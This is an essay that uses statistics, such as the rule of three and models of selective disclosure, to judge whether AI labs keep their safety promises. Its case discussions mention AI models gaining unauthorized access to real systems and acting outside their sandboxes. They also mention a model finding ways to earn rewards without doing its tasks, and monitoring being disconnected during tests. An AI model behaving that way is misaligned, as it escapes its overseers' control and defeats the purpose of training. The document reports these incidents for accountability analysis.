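A record with no breaches presents what statisticians call a zero-numerator problem, because the observed breach rate is zero divided by the number of tests. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives a rule of three. If something has not happened in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3/n.

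*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains where the rule comes from. If the chance of a breach is r, the chance of n cases without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest r reasonably compatible with the record. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3.0, and when r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

After four kept promises, r isn't small. The rule gives a maximum breach rate of 75%, so the keeping rate could be as low as 25%, but the exact lower limit is 47%. With three kept promises the rule allows a breach rate of 100%, which cannot be right for a lab that has just kept three promises, and with two it gives 150%. Eypasch recommends the rule only for more than 30 cases, although it is already quite close at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero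 Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne (2002) proposed replacing it with 3/(n + 1.7), which is nearly as easy to remember. For four cases this gives 53%, which matches the exact maximum breach rate to the nearest percentage point.

Even a correct lower limit can mislead when it is combined with others or used to rank labs. A cautious outsider might put the lower 95% limit of each of the three terms into the formula for reliability, but if the three errors are independent, the chance that all three rates are that low is only 1 in 8,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds the pessimism. Ranking labs by their lower limits is also a mistake, because a lab can rank higher just for having had more tests. A lab that has kept its promise in its only test has an exact lower limit of 0.05, while a lab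 that has broken five promises out of ten has a limit of 0.22.

Winkler and colleagues found a case in which a cautious estimate of a test's false-alarm rate backfired by making a disorder look less likely. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's upper limit for the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the mean of their own estimate gave her a 5.3% chance. An outsider who wants to forecast the next case should therefore use the mean, and quote the limit separately to show how uncertain the mean is.

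### Twenty-nine keeps in a row

How long would a perfect record have to be to establish that the keeping rate is above 0.9? A lab with a rate of exactly 0.9 has a 0.9ⁿ chance of keeping n promises in a row, and this has to fall below 5%. It is 5.2% at 28 keeps and 4.7% at 29, so the answer is 29. Jose (2023) gives the general formula, which quality engineers use to decide how many items to test:

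**n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(rate)**

It takes 29 kept promises in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that a lab keeps more than 90% of its promises. Showing a rate above 95% with the same confidence takes 59, and showing a rate above 90% with 90% confidence takes 22. NASA's standard method for checking that an inspection technique can find flaws in hardware also calls for 29 flawed specimens.

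Nobody can arrange for a lab to meet 29 dangerous thresholds the way engineers can make 29 flawed specimens. If each lab meets one written trigger every two years, as in 2025 and 2026, reaching 29 would take 58 years. Triggers may become more frequent as models improve, but the lab would also have to keep all 29 promises. With one breach, it would need 45 kept promises to reach the same standard. Counting kept promises in the public record is therefore unlikely to establish a keeping rate above 0.9, and a lab's supporters can't fairly cite four kept promises as if they established one.

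### Why a breach moves the estimate more than a keep

An outsider often needs to compare only two possible rates, say a lab that keeps 90% of its promises and one that keeps 60%. The first lab would keep four promises in a row with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and the second with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.130. The likelihood ratio is about 5 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. An outsider who began with odds of 3 to 1 against the higher rate would now have odds of about 5 to 3 in favour of it, a probability of 63%.

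A single breach has a probability of 0.1 at the first lab and 0.4 at the second, so it favours the lower rate of keeping promises by 4 to 1. Each kept promise favours the higher rate by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, so it takes between three and four of them to offset one breach.

A kept promise is only weak evidence of which kind of lab made it, because both would usually keep it. A breach is stronger evidence because it is common at one lab and rare at the other. If the better lab kept its promises 99% of the time, a kept promise would favour it by only 1.65 to 1, but a breach would count against it by 40 to 1.

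The rule of succession gives a similar result. After four kept promises, it puts the chance that the lab keeps the next one at 0.83. A fifth kept promise would raise the estimate to 0.86, and a breach would lower it to 0.71, a change five times as large. The outsider also thinks a kept promise is five times as likely as a breach, so the expected change is zero.

How much a kept or broken promise shows depends on how reliable people expected the lab to be, not on breaches being worse than keeps. If the choice were between a lab that keeps 10% of its promises and one that keeps 40%, a keep would favour the second by 4 to 1, while a breach would favour the first by only 1.5 to 1. A kept promise is therefore strong evidence about a lab that people expected to break its word. But frontier labs mostly claim to keep their promises, and for a lab like that a clear breach would be stronger evidence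 than a keep. It is therefore important to settle disputed cases, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, because moving one case from the keeps to the breaches changes the result more than adding several keeps.

### Cases that are not separate trials

All these calculations treat the four cases as independent, like four coin tosses, but real cases tend to come in clusters. OpenAI's measures in July and August 2026 followed the same breach at Hugging Face, and the same executives chose them under the same public scrutiny. If the company was going to act cautiously that summer, it was likely to do so several times.

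Researchers who test AI models have the same difficulty when several questions are about one passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get them all wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such tests and found that uncertainty intervals missed the true score too often when they ignored this grouping. The standard correction for grouped questions didn't fix this on small tests.

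A rough remedy is to work out how many independent cases the record is really worth. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the outcomes of any two cases, beyond what they share because the lab has a particular keeping rate. It is 0 if the cases are unrelated and 1 if the first outcome settles all the others. Correlation makes the average of n cases more variable, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the record is worth

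**effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

With four cases and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of cases is 4/2.5, or 1.6. Using 1.6 kept promises instead of four in the uniform-prior calculation lowers the mean from 0.83 to 0.72 and the 5% point from 0.55 to 0.32. The likelihood ratio between rates of 0.9 and 0.6 falls from 5 to about 1.9. Counting fractions of a kept promise is an approximation, and nobody can measure ρ from four cases, so it is best to try a few values.

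The formula also shows that more cases of the same kind would add little. A fifth promise kept in the same summer would raise the effective number from 1.60 to 1.67, and it could never pass 2 however many more were added. A promise kept in unrelated circumstances would raise it to 2.6. An outsider should therefore be more interested in one promise kept in a quiet year, when few people were watching, than in a series of promises kept during a scandal.

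### Old cases and a changing lab

The rate at which a lab keeps its promises may change when its leaders, rivals or owners change. Anthropic was a private company when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. On 19 November 2026 it made its stock market debut after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay reported. Its public shareholders may be less patient about delays, but a listed company must also make legal disclosures, which could make it harder to break a promise quietly. The 2025 case is therefore weaker evidence of how the company will behave in 2027, though the listing doesn't show whether the rate has gone up or down.

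Competition can also change how often a lab keeps its promises. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei describes a race in which American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lab that kept a promise when it had a comfortable lead might break it when a rival is six weeks behind.

An outsider can allow for such changes by halving the weight of each case for every year that has passed. Suppose the four keeps happened today, six months ago, a year ago and eighteen months ago. Their weights are 1, 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35, which add up to 2.6 cases instead of 4, and the mean falls from 0.83 to 0.78. The half-life of a year is a guess. If there was one abrupt change, such as a new chief executive, it makes more sense to cut the weight of everything before it by the same fraction. With either method, old breaches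 have to lose weight at the same rate as old keeps, or the outsider is just choosing the answer.

Discounting pulls the estimate back towards the prior, so it lowers the estimate only slightly for someone with a favourable prior. An outsider who suspects that the lab has got worse should change the prior and give the reason, because discounting does not account for that suspicion.

### Pooling several labs

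Since each lab has so few cases, adding them together can help, and surgery offers good evidence of this. *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (Dimick and Welch, 2008) looked at American hospitals where no Medicare patient had died after a particular operation in three years, and compared their death rates in the fourth year with those of other hospitals. For four of the five high-risk operations studied, the hospitals with perfect records did no better than the rest. For the fifth, pancreatic cancer surgery, they did worse, with 11.2% of patients dying compared with 8.7% elsewhere.

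The average for all hospitals would have been a much better forecast than a hospital's own perfect record. This is probably because a hospital that does very few operations can easily go three years without a death. At a death rate of 8.7%, a hospital that does four operations has about a 69% chance of having no deaths. Likewise, an AI lab that has faced only one or two tests is more likely to have a perfect record than an equally reliable lab that has faced ten.

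Pooling works when the labs are alike and have made similar promises. Hospitals doing the same operation meet this condition fairly well, but AI labs often don't. If one lab has kept four promises out of four and another has kept none out of four, the pooled rate of 50% describes neither lab. Pooling xAI's missed deadline for a document with Anthropic's decision to launch a model with extra safeguards would also mix two kinds of promise, making the result hard to interpret.

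Labs also react to the same events. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 both followed the same kind of incident. Counting them as two independent trials would exaggerate the evidence, just as it would to count several cases at one company that way.

A sensible compromise is to count other labs' cases at a reduced weight. Suppose a lab has kept its only tested promise, and similar labs have kept four and broken four between them. With a uniform prior, the lab's own record gives an estimate of 0.67, and pooling everything gives 0.55. Counting the other labs' cases at a quarter of their weight adds one kept promise and one broken one, which gives 0.60. The weight is a judgement about how alike the labs are, and the other labs' cases matter less as the lab builds up its own record. Full pooling is still useful for estimating how a typical lab behaves, which is what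 someone needs to know when deciding whether to rely on voluntary commitments at all, but not when choosing between two labs.

### Whether such small numbers are worth analysing

Four data points are few for this much arithmetic, but they may help answer the coarse question that someone judging a lab's promise usually has, such as whether the lab keeps its word most of the time. Eypasch wrote that a small series of operations "can say hardly anything about the safety of the technique", but surgeons worry about disasters that might happen once in a thousand operations, and it takes thousands of cases to learn about those.

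A lab that kept only 30% of its promises would keep four independent ones in a row less than 1% of the time. Under a uniform prior over the rate at which the lab keeps its promises, four kept promises raise the probability that this rate is above one half from 50% to 97%. They raise the probability that it is above 0.9 only from 10% to 41%. If the four cases carry only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, the updated probabilities drop to about 84% and 24%. The record therefore supports the conclusion that the lab probably doesn't treat its promises as worthless, but not that it almost always keeps them.

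The calculation also shows how much the next case could change the estimate. If it is independent of the others, a fifth kept promise would raise the 5% point from 0.55 to 0.61, and a breach would lower it to 0.42. An outsider who would still trust the lab either way doesn't need to follow the next case very closely. One who would stop trusting it after a breach should write that down now, before there is a breach to explain away.

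## Correcting for what the lab chooses to disclose

Four kept promises are much weaker evidence of a lab's reliability if outsiders would never have heard about a fifth that it broke. A lab usually gains by announcing that it kept a promise and loses by announcing that it broke one, so it may practice selective disclosure, reporting the outcomes that make it look good and withholding the others. Anyone who then judges the lab only by the visible cases commits survivorship bias, the error of generalizing from the cases that can still be seen when the missing ones are different.

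### How a lab that keeps half its promises can show a 90% record

Let r be the keeping rate, a the probability that a keep becomes public, and b the probability that a breach does. A fraction ra of all triggers then ends in a visible keep and a fraction (1 − r)b in a visible breach, so

**share of keeps among visible outcomes = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)**

Suppose 100 events trigger a lab's safety commitment and the lab keeps it in 50 of them, so the true rate of keeping it, r, is 0.5. If the public learns of 90% of the kept cases (a = 0.9) and 10% of the breaches (b = 0.1), it will hear of about 45 kept cases and 5 breaches. The lab will then appear to keep its commitment 90% of the time.

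The formula is simpler in odds:

**visible odds of a keep = true odds × a/b**

Here the true odds are 1 to 1 and a/b is 9, so the visible odds are 9 to 1. Another lab that keeps nine promises in ten and hides nothing would show the same odds. A longer record wouldn't help distinguish the two labs, because it would only make the estimate of the same 90% more precise.

Selective disclosure also makes each visible kept promise less informative. If outsiders see every outcome, a kept promise is 1.5 times as likely to come from a lab that keeps 90% of its promises as from one that keeps 60%. If they see 90% of kept promises (a = 0.9) and 10% of broken ones (b = 0.1), kept promises make up 98.8% of the visible outcomes at the better lab and 93.1% at the worse one. For an outsider who has no idea how many times the promises were tested, a visible kept promise then favours the better lab by only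 1.06 to 1. Four of them favour it by about 1.3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, so someone who began with a 25% probability that they were looking at the better lab ends up at 30% instead of 63%.

### Why silence should give a lab away, and often doesn't

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that hiding bad news shouldn't work. Suppose an inspector scores every lab from 0 to 100 on how well it kept a promise, and the scores are evenly spread. Each lab can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't fake the score.

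If no lab published, the public would assume each had the average score of 50. Labs above 50 would therefore gain by publishing. Once they had, the public would know the silent labs scored below 50 and would assume an average of 25, so labs between 25 and 50 would publish too. The assumed average would drop to 12.5, and so on until only the worst labs stayed silent. If a lab can only keep or breach its promise, the argument takes a single step, because every lab that kept its promise would announce it and the public would infer that the silent labs had breached theirs.

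The argument works only if the public knows that the lab has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where investors can't tell whether a manager has received any news. Suppose 100 labs each have a 20% chance this year of facing a situation that triggers their safety commitment, and that they keep the commitment half the time, announce it whenever they do, and hide every breach. On average, ten labs will announce that they kept their commitment, ten will hide a breach and eighty will have nothing to announce. The chance that a silent lab is hiding a breach is only one in nine, so the public has little reason to think badly of it.

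A lab sometimes stays silent about an incident because it hasn't detected it. In September, US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei about the three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained access to real systems. By the company's account, the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic was silent until then because it didn't know about the incidents, but an outsider couldn't have distinguished this from concealment.

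Disclosure must also do the lab little or no harm. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that when disclosure is harmful, mediocre performers stay silent along with the very worst. Suppose scores are spread evenly from zero upwards, and publishing one harms a lab as much as losing 10 points would. If every lab below some score x stays silent, the public assumes that they average x/2, so a lab scoring x gains by publishing only if x − 10 is more than x/2. The cut-off is therefore 20. AI labs do face this kind of harm, since a detailed account of how a lab guards its models would help anyone trying to steal them.

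Even when disclosure is free and everyone knows that there is something to disclose, the public still has to draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender could show it to a second player, the receiver, or send nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

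According to the theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1. Senders did reveal the high numbers, but they often withheld the low ones, and they benefited because receivers who saw nothing guessed too high on average. If senders withheld every 1 and half of the 2s, for example, the right guess after seeing nothing would be 1.33, while a receiver who thought silence was uninformative would guess 3. Senders predicted the guesses accurately on average, so they seem to have understood that withholding low numbers helped them.

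Receivers became more suspicious when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. People who follow AI labs seldom get such feedback, since they may never learn what happened in the cases a lab kept quiet about. Film audiences should find it easier to learn suspicion, but *To Review or Not to Review?* (Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, 2012) found that films which studios had withheld from critics earned more at American box offices than similar films that critics had reviewed. An outsider assessing a lab should therefore estimate explicitly how much the lab's silence counts against it, because intuition will probably be too generous.

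### What a silent trigger is worth

A silent trigger is one that outsiders know has occurred but whose outcome they never learn. The lab may have kept its promise without the news getting out, or broken it without the news getting out:

**P(silence) = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − b)**

The probability of silence can also be written as 1 − b − r(a − b). If kept promises are more likely than broken ones to become public, a − b is positive, and labs that break more of their promises are silent more often. For the lab that keeps half its promises, with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.05 + 0.45, or 0.5. Only a tenth of those silent cases are kept promises.

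With the same a and b, a silent trigger has a probability of 0.18 at a lab that keeps 90% of its promises and 0.42 at one that keeps 60%. It is therefore about 2.3 times as likely at the worse lab, while a visible breach is 4 times as likely. After four keeps, the outsider's probability that the lab was the better one rose from 25% to 63%, assuming there had been no other cases. Learning of one silent trigger lowers it to 42%.

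| a (keeps made public) | b (breaches made public) | Visible record of a lab that keeps half its promises | Chance that a silent case at that lab was a keep | Likelihood ratio of a silent trigger (90% lab against 60% lab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% | 17% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% | 78% | 1.3 |

In the last row, silence is weak evidence that the lab kept its promise. This happens with routine promises, such as running an internal check every month. Nobody announces that the check took place, but a missed one might well reach a journalist. An outsider therefore has to ask, for each promise, whether keeping or breaking it would be more likely to make the news. Treating all silence as evidence of a breach would be unfair to a lab that quietly does what it said.

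Meta disclosed a hacking incident in August 2026. If Meta's framework required a pause, the incident may be a silent trigger, because outsiders don't know whether the company paused anything afterwards.

### Counting triggers without relying on the lab

Nobody knows a and b, but an outsider who knows how many triggers there were can estimate a range for how often the lab kept its promise, without guessing what the lab hides. Suppose there were ten triggers, and the public has seen six keeps and one breach. The visible record is six out of seven, or 86%. The other three cases could all have been breaches or all keeps, so the lab kept its promise in between 60% and 90% of the ten, which is a wide range.

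The count of triggers has to come from somewhere other than the lab, because a lab that leaves a breach out of its list of outcomes can just as easily leave the trigger out of its list of triggers. If the lab mentions triggers only when it also reports its response, outsiders will never see a trigger without a reported response, and they will be back at the 86% figure.

Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. He complained that its reply of 24 August did not address the question. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the incidents Anthropic has disclosed are most of the total or a small part of it.

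Outsiders can easily count some triggers, such as model releases and passed deadlines. This probably explains why so many of the accusations against labs concern late documents, like Google's model card and xAI's revised framework. Labs may be no worse at publishing documents than at pausing dangerous training runs, but outsiders can see when a document is missing. A good record on public deadlines, where b is close to 1, does not establish that a lab keeps its promises about internal training, where b may be close to 0.

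Victims and outside testers provide another partial count of breaches. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and reported the incident itself. Such cases also give a rough estimate of the share of its breaches that a lab discloses. If outside sources uncover four breaches and the lab had already announced one of them, it discloses perhaps a quarter of its breaches. An estimate from four cases is very uncertain, and it is valid only if the outsiders found the breaches independently.

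### The White House commitments

The largest attempt to check AI companies' promises shows how hard it is to tell bad behaviour from non-disclosure. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and researching risks to society. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and scored all 16 companies on them.

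The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the documents weren't good enough or the researchers found none. They used material published by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have honoured a commitment without publishing evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

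If the documents are accurate, the score is therefore a product:

**score = P(company complied) × P(it published proof, given that it complied)**

The 17% for weight security could mean that companies did 17% of what they promised and documented all of it, that they did everything and documented 17%, or that they did half and documented a third of that. The last two are quite plausible for security, because a company has good reasons not to describe how it detects insider threats. Also, some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

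The 53% is therefore a risky starting estimate of how often AI companies keep their word. If the companies had published proof of only two thirds of what they did, they would have complied with about 80% of the indicators. The true figure could also be lower than 53%, since the method relies on the companies' descriptions of themselves. The six highest-ranked companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they may have complied more than the others or only published more.

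The score is most informative for the commitment on public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. A company that publishes no report on a model's limitations has broken that commitment, whatever it knows privately.

A less formal check in 2024 ran into the same difficulty. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed labs for AI Lab Watch, said that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. For instance, several offered rewards for reporting bugs but excluded important problems with the models themselves. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, pointed out that even when a company said it had attacked its own model to find weaknesses, outsiders didn't know what it had tested for or what it had found.

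### Anthropic's pause in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its Risk Report and stated that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a several-week training pause.

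Anthropic gave no start date, but the pause was almost certainly under way on 14 August. If it had started later, it could have lasted at most 17 days, which Anthropic would hardly have called "several weeks", especially as most of it was already over. The disclosure also describes its contents as changes from "the past month".

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports the company's account that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and to harden its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run. This account and Anthropic's 14 August statement can both be true. The earlier statement was about its most capable models as a whole, on the condition that safeguards were in place, and Anthropic had paused the environments where those safeguards weren't ready yet. But someone reading the 14 August statement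 would reasonably have believed, for the next 17 days, that Anthropic had not needed to stop anything.

This is an odd case of selective disclosure because the company held back news that many people would have welcomed. A pause is partly an admission that something was unsafe, and that may be awkward to publish alongside a reassuring report. By the end of August, a pause had become easier to admit. OpenAI had announced its own, and Nolan wrote that the two companies appeared to be competing over which was more attuned to safety concerns.

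In the same post, Anthropic described two earlier measures. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. An outsider listing Anthropic's safety measures in July would have missed both. Neither measure counts as a keep, because neither was a response to a published trigger. But they suggest that a lab may go months without announcing even actions that reflect well on it, and that *a* can be well below 1.

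Anthropic also publishes things that make it look bad. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls a gap in the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 the most serious item in the August report. Until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic. Whether this was a breach depends on whether the policy required filters on that traffic. But the May 2025 launch is Anthropic's clearest kept promise, and outsiders could not have known about the gap for more than a year.

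Voluntary admissions like this are evidence that b is above zero. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reads these documents closely, treats the admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report* as a moderately positive sign, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His condition matters because a lab could build trust by admitting medium-sized failures while hiding large ones. An outsider should allow for b being lower for serious breaches than for minor ones.

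### Amodei's list of costly decisions

Amodei says Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead, and he links to a list he posted in October as support. He wrote it in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had published a list of nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both lists.

Amodei's examples include supporting Senate Bill 53, applying very strict biological filters, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US Department of War. Calvin's include $500 billion in deals for computing power, Anthropic's weakening of its commitments to slow down or stop, and a letter to Congress that played down the hacking incidents and the company later walked back. Amodei answered that some of Calvin's items were ordinary business and that the policy changes were needed for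 flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled other items better.

Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a good deal, and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) returned to the claim in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and reached much the same verdict, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

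Even if every example is accurate, the list can't show how often Anthropic makes such choices. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions a year in which safety and revenue conflict. It could list nine examples whether it chose safety 10 times or 90. The list rules out a company that never gives anything up, but it hardly distinguishes between the other possibilities. Calvin's list of complaints has the same weakness, since a critic could find nine about any large company.

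An outsider could run a better test by choosing the sample before looking at the decisions. For example, they could take every model released in a given year and check whether the lab delayed it, restricted it or shipped it on schedule. The sample would then include the routine releases that neither Amodei nor Calvin had any reason to mention.

### What makes breaches public

California's Senate Bill 53 raises b for some promises. Since January 2026 it has required a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its assessments of catastrophic risk and the steps it took under its framework. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements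 about whether it is following its framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests and injured nobody, so they may well fall outside it. Incident reports also go to the state, not the public. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals, which will help count incidents across the industry but not at any one lab.

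The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They also agree to report serious incidents, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Most of this is confidential, and signatories publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risks.

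Neither text requires a lab to tell the public that it met the condition for pausing an internal training run and carried on. Outsiders still depend mainly on insiders to reveal this. Senate Bill 53 protects employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law doesn't require the company to publish these reports, and it doesn't protect employees for telling a journalist.

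Outside reviewers can reveal only what their contracts allow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that METR based its review of that section of the August Risk Report solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaints about how Anthropic presented the available evidence. Reviews like these can catch a bad argument, but a reviewer who sees only the lab's report is poorly placed to notice what it leaves out.

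METR's later investigation of the hacking incidents has better terms. Anthropic agreed to show METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. That gives METR a chance of finding cases that the company missed or didn't mention. Labs can also withhold access altogether, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. The public learned of this from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

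Leaks and press reports are unpredictable, but sometimes they are the only source. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) describes how 29 lawmakers questioned OpenAI after Reuters reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests of its models. Their letter put the report on the record and gave OpenAI a reason to respond, but unlike a subpoena, it didn't compel an answer. Anthropic replied to a similar letter without releasing the logs Representative Casar had requested.

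## Correcting for promises that were changed or never tested

An outsider who hears about every kept and broken promise can still overestimate a lab's reliability, because a promise that the lab withdraws or rewrites before it is tested counts as neither. Suppose a lab has made 100 promises, of which it would keep 60 and break 40. It foresees 30 of the 40 failures and rewrites those promises in time. The other 70 are then tested, and the lab keeps 60 and breaks 10, a keeping rate of 86%. People who relied on the original 100 promises got what the lab had promised only 60% of the time.

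More disclosure would not correct this form of survivorship bias, since every entry in the record is already true. The outsider has to estimate the other two factors in reliability, the chance that the promise still stands and the chance that the lab recognises the trigger. In this example, 70% of the promises still stand when their triggers occur. If the lab recognises every trigger, 0.70 × 0.86 gives the correct figure of 60%.

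### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the first version, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back their release, if it became able to build them faster than it could meet their safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

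The pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

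On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with company plans, public goals and a risk report every three to six months. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor about to match it can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the appendix. But the leading labs are only a few months apart, so the first condition is unlikely to be met, and outsiders could hardly check the second.

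Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which left it with a weak public case for action by other companies or governments. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, has written that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

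Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original pledge, but he had helped develop the idea of such policies. He says he always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. By his account, the company's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, which he thinks would also have been bad for safety. He also argues that the old policy distorted risk assessment, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences for the company. He concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

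Critics mainly complain that Anthropic benefited from the impression that its policy was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in a way it could not later back out of. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, scolded someone for writing that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka replies that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment whenever they like. Another critic, aysja, argues that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then promise.

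These critics mostly don't think that Anthropic should have paused just because its old policy required it. Habryka calls that policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than silently breaking the promise later. He has also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important by doing so.

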